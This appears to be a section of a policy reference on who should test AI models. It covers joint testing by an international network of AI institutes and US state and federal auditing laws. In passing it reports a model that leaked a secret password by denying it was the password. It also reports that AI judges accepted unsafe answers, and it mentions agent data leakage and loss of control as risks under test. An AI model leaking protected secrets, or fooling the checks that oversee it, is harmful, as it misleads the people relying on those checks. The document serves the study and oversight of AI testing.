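A third AI model judged the answers, and people then checked its verdicts. The reviewers disagreed with it in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. For one model, Japanese annotators found 81 of 400 answers unacceptable. The AI judge accepted 40 of those 81, so relying on it alone would have halved the reported failure rate. In a French test, the model was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012", and the judge accepted this.

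Human annotators also disagreed with each other. For example, an English and a French annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French annotator thought the details were specific enough to help an offender. But Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the models' answers.

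In the second exercise, the annotators could see the AI judge's verdict before giving their own. The third exercise kept the verdicts on a separate sheet, and disagreement between annotators and the judge ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the judge and language. The third exercise also used harder tasks and different models, so hiding the verdicts may explain only part of the increase from the second exercise.

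### What shared software settles

Inspect is free testing software from the British institute. A tester specifies the tasks, the model's prompts and tools, and the scoring rule. Inspect then runs the test and records each step in a common format, so another institute can run the same test or read the log. Singapore has its own free toolkit, Moonshot. The institutes used both in the first exercise to see how well the two tools worked together.

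In the third exercise, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia used Inspect to test whether two AI agents could solve hacking puzzles. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), the same tools, and the same temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Each institute then changed some settings and kept the rest constant.

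Most changes had little effect on the success rate, which is encouraging for comparisons between institutes. Temperature was the exception, since raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier puzzles by about 39%. It barely affected the other model, possibly because that model had additional settings that limited randomness. Two institutes could therefore use the same software and temperature and still test two models under conditions that aren't equivalent.

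Sharing software also doesn't guarantee that a task works. In one puzzle, the agents were told to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agents needed a file from the internet that their virtual computer could not reach, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such technical problems in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The agents could sometimes work around these problems, so the figures don't show how many puzzles were impossible.

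If three institutes ran the puzzle with the wrong file name, their results would be comparable, but all three would underestimate the model. The institutes found the faults by reading the agents' logs, and a common log format makes that easier for them and for outsiders.

The network completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for third-party evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks and keep settings and scoring comparable. Agents are the network's next subject. The guidance is voluntary, but a government could make it binding by requiring it in contracts.

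### What repeated tests cost

The 2022 HELM run took an average of about $1,300 in fees and 670 hours of specialised computing for each of its 30 models. The more recent set of agent tests cost $40,000, an average of about $4,400 for each of its nine models.

The bill for testing agents depends heavily on the settings. The 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, could use up to about 3 billion tokens per model. Suppose a million tokens cost $2:

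| Token limit per attempt | Attempts per task | Highest possible cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 10 | $11,900 |
| 2.5 million | 10 | $5,950 |
| 1 million | 10 | $2,380 |
| 1 million | 5 | $1,190 |

Seah and colleagues found that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and that extra tokens helped little even before 1 million. Going beyond five attempts also did little to reduce uncertainty about the scores. Another institute could use these findings to test similar models for a fifth of the baseline cost without repeating the experiment. It would have to check the limit again for stronger models, which may make better use of extra tokens.

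Testing takes staff time as well as computing. In the fraud and data-leak part of the third exercise, two models attempted 156 tasks in nine languages, which produced about 2,800 records for people to read. At ten minutes each, reading them would take nearly 470 hours, not counting the time needed to translate about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 software tools. Dividing the work by language lets each institute use staff it already has, while a single agency would need to hire or borrow speakers of each language.

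### Who controlled the exercises

Adan and colleagues examined the role of each of the network's ten members and split authority over a test's design into two kinds. An institute has framework authority if it decides what counts as harm, how to score answers and how to analyse the results. It has content authority if it contributes tasks, data or languages to a framework that somebody else set. In the joint exercises, authority over infrastructure depended mainly on who ran the models.

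| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its staff checked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Some of these mentioned M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service that a test-writer elsewhere might not have thought of. But Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guide, and there is no record of Kenya running any model.

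Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running models. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents can't show whether either country chose its role. A report may also leave out work an institute did.

They also point out that the AI judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and suggest that the people best placed to notice such failures had the least control over the scoring. The second exercise fits this explanation less well, since the judge did worst in Japanese, the language of one of the leading institutes. A shortage of training data probably explains much of the problem in Telugu and Kiswahili, no matter who runs the exercise.

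In the language tests, Singapore acted almost as a central laboratory. It ran the main tests, wrote the annotators' instructions, supplied the scoring tool and led the analysis. The hacking tests were less centralised, because three institutes ran the models and three more helped analyse the results. The leads also had much less power than a single agency would have. Nearly all the models tested had open weights, so a member that doubted a result could repeat the test if it had enough computing power. But a developer could give only the lead access to an unreleased model, and then nobody else could check the result.

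Adan and colleagues want every participating institute to get direct access to the models and to lead at least one group of tasks, including its scoring. That would make the institutes more independent of the leads, but results would be harder to compare if each institute scored answers in its own way. As a compromise, all institutes could run a small common set of tasks with the same scoring, and each could also design and run its own tests.

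### The consortium proposal and today's network

Before the network existed, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a more ambitious plan in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. They thought there were too few kinds of evaluators, some dangers got too little attention, and evaluators had trouble sharing what they learned. Their proposed consortium of AI developers and outside evaluators would set priorities, delegate evaluations and deal with accreditation.

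One argument for a central coordinator is that it simplifies communication. Six developers, ten evaluators and ten governments form 325 possible pairs, but they would need only 26 links if each dealt with one coordinator. The coordinator wouldn't need to run any tests. But developers that belong to it might try to steer it away from tests they dislike.

The network has a narrower job. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Developers and private evaluators aren't members, although some industry and civil-society groups attended its 2026 meeting in Seoul. The UK government says Britain became coordinator when the network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name. The American consortium run by NIST is closer to the 2023 proposal in membership. MeriTalk reports that it brought together more than 280 organisations, including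 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. But the consortium is a national body that develops guidelines and standards.

The United States is still a member of the network, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of practices the members agreed on. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, but the other institutes used its free version of one set of hacking puzzles. Free tools can therefore keep one country's work useful to the others even when that country does not participate.

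Institutes can also cooperate without the whole network. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) describes how it and its Korean counterpart tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary use, a problem that had come up in the third exercise.

Voluntary cooperation has been enough for the institutes to find errors in each other's work, share software, and agree on general good practice. The large exercises also needed a lead to prepare common instructions, run most of the tests, and combine the results, but different institutes led different parts. Neither the network nor its leads can require a developer to provide a model, make sure somebody tests for every serious danger, or decide what score is good enough for release.

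## Laws, proposals and surveys on dividing the work

The joint exercises depended on developers and governments agreeing to take part. A law can remove that choice for developers. Recent laws and proposals offer several ways of making outside checks compulsory, or of persuading developers to accept them without a law:

- Under approval regulation, a developer may not release a model until a public agency has accepted the evidence for it.
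- A 2025 Senate bill would set up a testing programme for advanced models in the Energy Department.
- Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor every year. California will officially recognise auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would do both.
- Under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, companies have promised to hire outside auditors.
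- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the private regulator of American stockbrokers.
- The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, wants a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies.

The table divides each design into the six functions of testing.

| Design | Pays | Writes the methods | Runs the tests | Judges the results | Checks the testers | Acts on a failure |
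|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval agency on the FDA model | Developer | Agency | Developer or its contractors | Agency | Agency | Agency |
| Energy Department bill | Public budget | Energy Department | Energy Department | Energy Department | Congress | Congress, plus fines for refusing to take part |
| Illinois | Developer | Developer, in its own safety framework | Developer | Auditor hired by the developer | No body named | State attorney general |
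| California | Usually the company assessed | Auditor, within state criteria | Auditor | Auditor | A state agency | Courts, under other laws |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developer | Federal testing centre | Developer and licensed IVO | Licensed IVO | Federal testing centre | US attorney general and other agencies |
| White House Accord | Company | Government, with standards due in 2027 | Company and its auditor | Auditor hired by the company | No body named | Company |
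| Industry-funded standards body | Developers | The body | The body | The body | A federal supervisor | The body or its supervisor |
| Clearinghouse | Developers, through a fee | Clearinghouse sets minimum standards | Assigned auditor | Assigned auditor | Clearinghouse | Regulators and courts, in Kalkar and colleagues' similar scheme |

Only the Energy Department bill would have a government body run most of the tests itself. The other designs differ mainly in who chooses the testers, who checks them and what happens after a bad result.

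### Approval by a public agency

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes an approval scheme for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need permission before a large training run and again before releasing the model. The first approval resembles the FDA's power to stop a human trial before it starts. It would also address the danger of a model doing harm inside the company, which a check just before release would come too late to prevent.

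The best argument for approval is that the company has to prove its product is safe, a point the AI Now Institute draws from drug regulation.

But the agency would need to decide how much evidence is enough, and AI testing can't yet support that decision for most risks. For this reason, the British institute declined to certify models as safe. Salvador himself lists reliable experiments and clear requirements for release among the main difficulties. Supporters can reply that an agency could start with a few dangers that testers know how to measure, and give provisional approval with conditions. That would make the agency useful sooner but leave most everyday harms to others.

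Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Energy Department bill in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part in the testing programme before releasing those models, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would not require models to pass the tests, and the department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress.

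The Energy Department is a sensible choice for some of this work because its laboratories already employ people who handle nuclear secrets, but it has no such advantage in testing a chatbot that advises patients. The department's head also answers to the president, so the bill would not protect the testers from the kind of pressure the American testing centre faced in 2026.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed dividing the work between private testers and government. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes his June essay, which compares AI models to aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

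The effect would depend on when the government could use that power. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill from Anthropic would allow action only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could cause at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agency that had to wait for evidence of imminent danger would be far weaker than the FDA, which can refuse a drug simply because the evidence for it is poor.

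### Illinois requires audits

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, with SB 315. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from January 2028 these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency.

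The auditor examines whether the company has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, not whether its models are safe. The company writes its own framework, including the threshold at which it treats a model as dangerous. If it sets the threshold too high and follows the framework carefully, an honest auditor could report full compliance. The melon farm that scored 96 out of 100 shows how much an audit depends on the standard used.

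The case for compulsory audits is that they reach developers that would never volunteer. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but some later developers may be less willing.

One objection is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. The law requires the auditor to be competent and financially independent, but Kalkar and colleagues find that it names no authority to decide who qualifies. The attorney general can sue a company that fails to get a proper audit, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue, whereas the EU could fine the same company 3% or more. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

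The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most harms that ordinary users might experience. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. The definition would not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of patients the wrong dose, one at a time.

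### California recognises auditors

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. They address who may call themselves an AI auditor, a question Illinois left open.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the official summary of the first law. By January 2029, California's Government Operations Agency must set up a public register of auditors where anyone can report misconduct. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with state AI law without registering. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

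The second law, SB 813, creates a higher status for auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks, who are called IVOs in California. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to write application rules, selection criteria and procedures for suspending an IVO by January 2028. Kalkar and colleagues instead write that would-be IVOs must be designated by 2028.

Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, and SB 813 states this explicitly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several earlier bills that originally required audits. Some lost that requirement before they passed, and another lost it before the governor vetoed the bill. Trade associations objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures or professional rules. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of any framework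 for deciding who could audit and how.

The best argument for California's approach is that if a state requires audits before there are competent auditors, companies will buy whatever audits are available. But few firms will train auditors when they may never have customers. SB 813 gives companies one incentive to be audited, because a court can consider the audit if someone sues over harm from an AI system, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

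Connecticut's pilot scheme offers a similar reward. The state can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its risk standards, and a company that passes gets "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Such legal benefits may attract companies that want a lenient assessment. CDT warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

California's rules on independence are also weaker than they first appear. An IVO may take money from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents a crude bribe, but it doesn't stop the company from choosing a different IVO the next year. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bans this only while the auditor is working on the audit.

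IVOs must send the state a yearly report on their methods, funding and governance. SB 813 does not require them to publish what they found about any AI system.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and the other fields that use AI. Lawmakers dropped the commission and told the agency to convene working groups, which must include engineers from competing companies and AI safety experts. The Chamber represents businesses that would face the standards, but its point about expertise is sound. A single agency can still publish one standard if it gets specialists from many fields to write it.

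Even supervising testers costs money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. By comparison, the federal centre that tests AI models has a yearly budget of $10 million. Registration fees should cover part of California's costs.

Other states are moving more slowly. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would let the attorney general license them on a voluntary basis.

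### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would write the federal testing centre into law. The centre would license IVOs and could suspend bad ones. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an IVO to check it twice a year, and the centre could refer a developer's violations to the attorney general.

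The two representatives introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, in July. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the legislative text for one part of the draft. The bill also requires checks by licensed IVOs every six months. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

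A developer that releases a model every two months would bring out about three between six-monthly checks. This matters less if the IVO examines the company's procedures, which should change more slowly than its models. Under the bill's definitions (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026), giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can let an IVO test a model before the duties attached to deployment begin.

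National licensing would give evaluators one set of rules instead of fifty, and the draft would override some state AI laws. That is attractive to developers who face different requirements in Illinois and California, but a weak federal law could replace a stronger state one.

Under the draft, the federal centre would both evaluate AI systems and license the private evaluators that do similar work, and these two jobs may conflict. Kalkar and colleagues argue that whoever designates IVOs should not conduct evaluations. A centre that had publicly found a model safe might be slow to license an evaluator known for disagreeing. But officials who never run a test would have trouble recognising a bad one. As a reasonable compromise, the centre could keep a team that repeats some IVO tests, while a separate office with its own head makes the licensing decisions.

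Political control is a more serious problem. The centre lost two directors in 2026 and, on instruction, stopped publishing most model reviews. If the officials who gave that instruction could also withdraw an IVO's licence, they could pressure private evaluators that currently don't depend on them. A right of appeal to a court would reduce this danger.

The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits unless they commit wilful misconduct. Without this protection, small evaluators might be unable to risk examining a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But a merely careless IVO could lose little except its licence. California's trade associations had instead asked for auditors to face legal consequences for negligence.

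### Auditors under the White House Accord

The Accord's main advantage is that it needs no new law. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Illinois, by contrast, will not require its first audit until 2028.

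The minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Companies will therefore have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors should check.

Professional auditors noticed the gap quickly. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do the work. Similarly, a commercial auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both have an interest in the answer, but New York's emissions garages suggest that they are right about the problem.

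A defender of the Accord could fairly argue that working audits in 2027 would teach legislators more than another year of drafting, if the companies publish enough for others to learn from. Kalkar and colleagues fear that self-regulation will make people take the idea of independent verification less seriously. The experience of embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI shows that much depends on the terms of access and publication, which the government could include in the January standards.

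### An industry-funded standards body

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis proposed a body for frontier AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees stockbrokers in the United States. The industry pays for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe a body that would test AI models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA.

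A private body funded by industry could pay specialists far more than a government salary, and it can change its methods without waiting for Congress. Thirty days for testing would also be better than the few days some testers get now. By the British institute's estimates, that is enough for light and standard tests, but not for several weeks of expert red-teaming as well.

The analogy with FINRA fails because FINRA has thousands of member firms and can risk offending one of them. If six AI developers funded a similar body equally, each would provide about 17% of its budget, and any of them could leave while membership was voluntary. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the issuers of securities. FINRA addresses this problem by having more public governors than industry ones, but critics worry that the public governors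 gradually acquire conflicts of interest too.

They also warn that tests of frontier models would produce national security secrets, which FINRA's examinations don't. A body with early access to every leading model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. And foreign governments may not accept an American body, paid by American companies, as a judge of international standards.

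The three writers have relevant experience, since Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. They don't reject the idea. They would separate the money for three kinds of work:

- Writing the definition of a safe and properly tested model. No money from AI companies should pay for this.
- Building shared testing tools. Developers should pay, through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
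- Evaluating the models. Institutions with a record of public service should do this, for example RAND for national security and CDT for civil rights.

They would also tie funding to access in multi-year agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Results would come as public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for people with clearance.

This design would keep the main benefit of Hassabis's proposal, steady money for expensive tools, and limit what the money can influence. One weakness is that CDT campaigns on AI policy, so it would need rules about its own conflicts of interest if it judged models. Another is that evaluators who share tools could all miss the same problems. Nguyen and colleagues want shared tools because they make results comparable, but evaluators would also need some freedom to use other methods.

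Their claim that no institution has evaluated frontier models "at scale" is debatable because the British institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Their preference for certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than one version of a model is easier to defend.

### Following an audit through a clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, help new auditing firms get started, and decide which auditor examines which company. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory version and work out the later stages in detail. Combining the two, an audit of the medicines chatbot from the start of this reference could go like this:

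1. The company pays its fee into a common fund. The fee depends on how much work the system will need, and the company pays before anybody knows the result.
2. The clearinghouse picks an accredited auditor that knows about medicines and has no ties to the company. An auditor accredited for classroom software would not qualify.
3. Before testing, the auditor writes down the question, the version of the chatbot, the methods and the evidence it needs. An oversight body checks that its requests for information are reasonable.
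4. The company objects to handing over some usage records and has to suggest an alternative. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
5. The auditor runs the tests. If important records turn out not to exist, it can report that the evidence was insufficient, so the company gains nothing by withholding them.
6. The company sees the findings and can correct faults or dispute them. The auditor repeats the relevant tests after a correction and looks for new problems that it may have caused. A second panel of auditors considers technical disputes.
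7. The company and the oversight body get the full report. The public gets a statement of what the auditor tested, the result and its limits. A regulator can see everything if it needs to act.
8. The oversight body later re-examines some audits. It chooses some at random and others because the stakes were high or somebody complained.

The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests, and neither the company nor the first auditor could block its use. Like the successful reform in Gujarat, the proposal includes an assigned auditor, central payment and re-checks. It lacks Gujarat's bonus for accuracy, which would be harder to calculate for an AI audit than for an audit of chimney emissions.

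The plan also depends on many institutions that don't exist yet. A dispute that went through arbitration, correction and a second panel could easily last longer than the two months before the next model. The oversight body could publish an interim result while the dispute continues, which would at least stop a company from benefiting from delay.

FAS's opt-in fee looks like the weakest part of its proposal. A company that expects a bad result can stay out, and if only careful companies join, the clearinghouse will mostly examine the systems that least need it. Hospitals and government departments might refuse to buy from companies outside the scheme, but that would work only for products sold to large institutions, not for a free chatbot. Kalkar and colleagues' compulsory fee is better protection against companies staying out.

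A scheme that relies on voluntary funding can also lose it in later years. Meta put $130 million over six years into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still relies on the company to add more. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an outside organisation manage a common fund, which could ease the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money. It adds that funding is not enough without professional rules for assessors.

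FAS would rather have the government oversee private auditors than have an agency do the testing, partly because of two Supreme Court decisions. One, in 2024, ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. The other, *Slaughter*, made it easier for presidents to dismiss the heads of agencies. But a federal clearinghouse might also be open to presidential influence, since a president who controlled it could affect which auditors it accredited and where it sent them. Assigning qualified auditors at random would leave officials with less to influence. It would also be harder to pressure a dozen separate firms at once than a single testing agency.

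### What experts and the public prefer

Kalkar and colleagues describe a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026) on IVOs. Respondents thought IVOs were mainly useful where the possible harm was "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was too weak. They considered technical expertise the most important condition for a credible check.

Respondents rated a mixture of IVOs and other mechanisms "at least as favorably" as IVOs alone for catching real harms. This mildly supports a mixture, because the result would be the same if respondents saw no difference. Kalkar and colleagues' account omits the number of respondents, so it is hard to say how much weight the survey deserves.

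*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. Of those who replied, 98% agreed that laboratories should commission outside audits of their models. They may have been more concerned about safety than those who didn't reply. The statement was about what laboratories should do, so people who wanted a single agency and people who wanted many private evaluators could both agree with it.

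Kalkar and colleagues also cite two polls of Americans.

| Pollster | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University (2026) | Guardrails for AI | About 90% |
| Quinnipiac University (2026) | Compulsory "independent safety standards", even if AI develops more slowly | 86% |
| Fathom (2025) | Trusting "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails | 56% |
| Fathom (2025) | A positive impression of IVOs | 67% |
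| Fathom (2025) | IVOs as "an important first step" | 70% |

Fathom sponsored SB 813 and promotes IVOs, so it had a stake in the answers. Its poll could still be accurate, but few people had heard of an IVO in 2025, so respondents' impressions must have depended heavily on how the question described one. The phrase "an important first step" is also easy to agree with. If the same people answered both questions, at least 3% of them called IVOs an important first step without having a positive impression of them.

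The wording of the questions leaves far more room for doubt than sampling error does. With 1,000 respondents, the 56% figure would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. But "independent safety standards" could come from an approval agency, a FINRA-style body or a group of universities, so the 86% who wanted them did not choose between the designs in the first table.

A large majority of respondents to the Quinnipiac poll supported the standards even after being told that they could slow development. This might reassure a legislator who worries that voters would blame the government for delaying a new model. Opinion also affects whether a certificate is useful, since patients and hospitals will act on it only if they believe it.

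But polls can't show whether an auditor finds faults. Experts who have tested models or run audits can better judge where a design might fail, but they too would mostly be predicting how institutions that don't exist yet will behave. In Gujarat, the people involved already knew that the pollution reports were unreliable, but it took a two-year trial to show that changing how auditors were chosen and paid would help.
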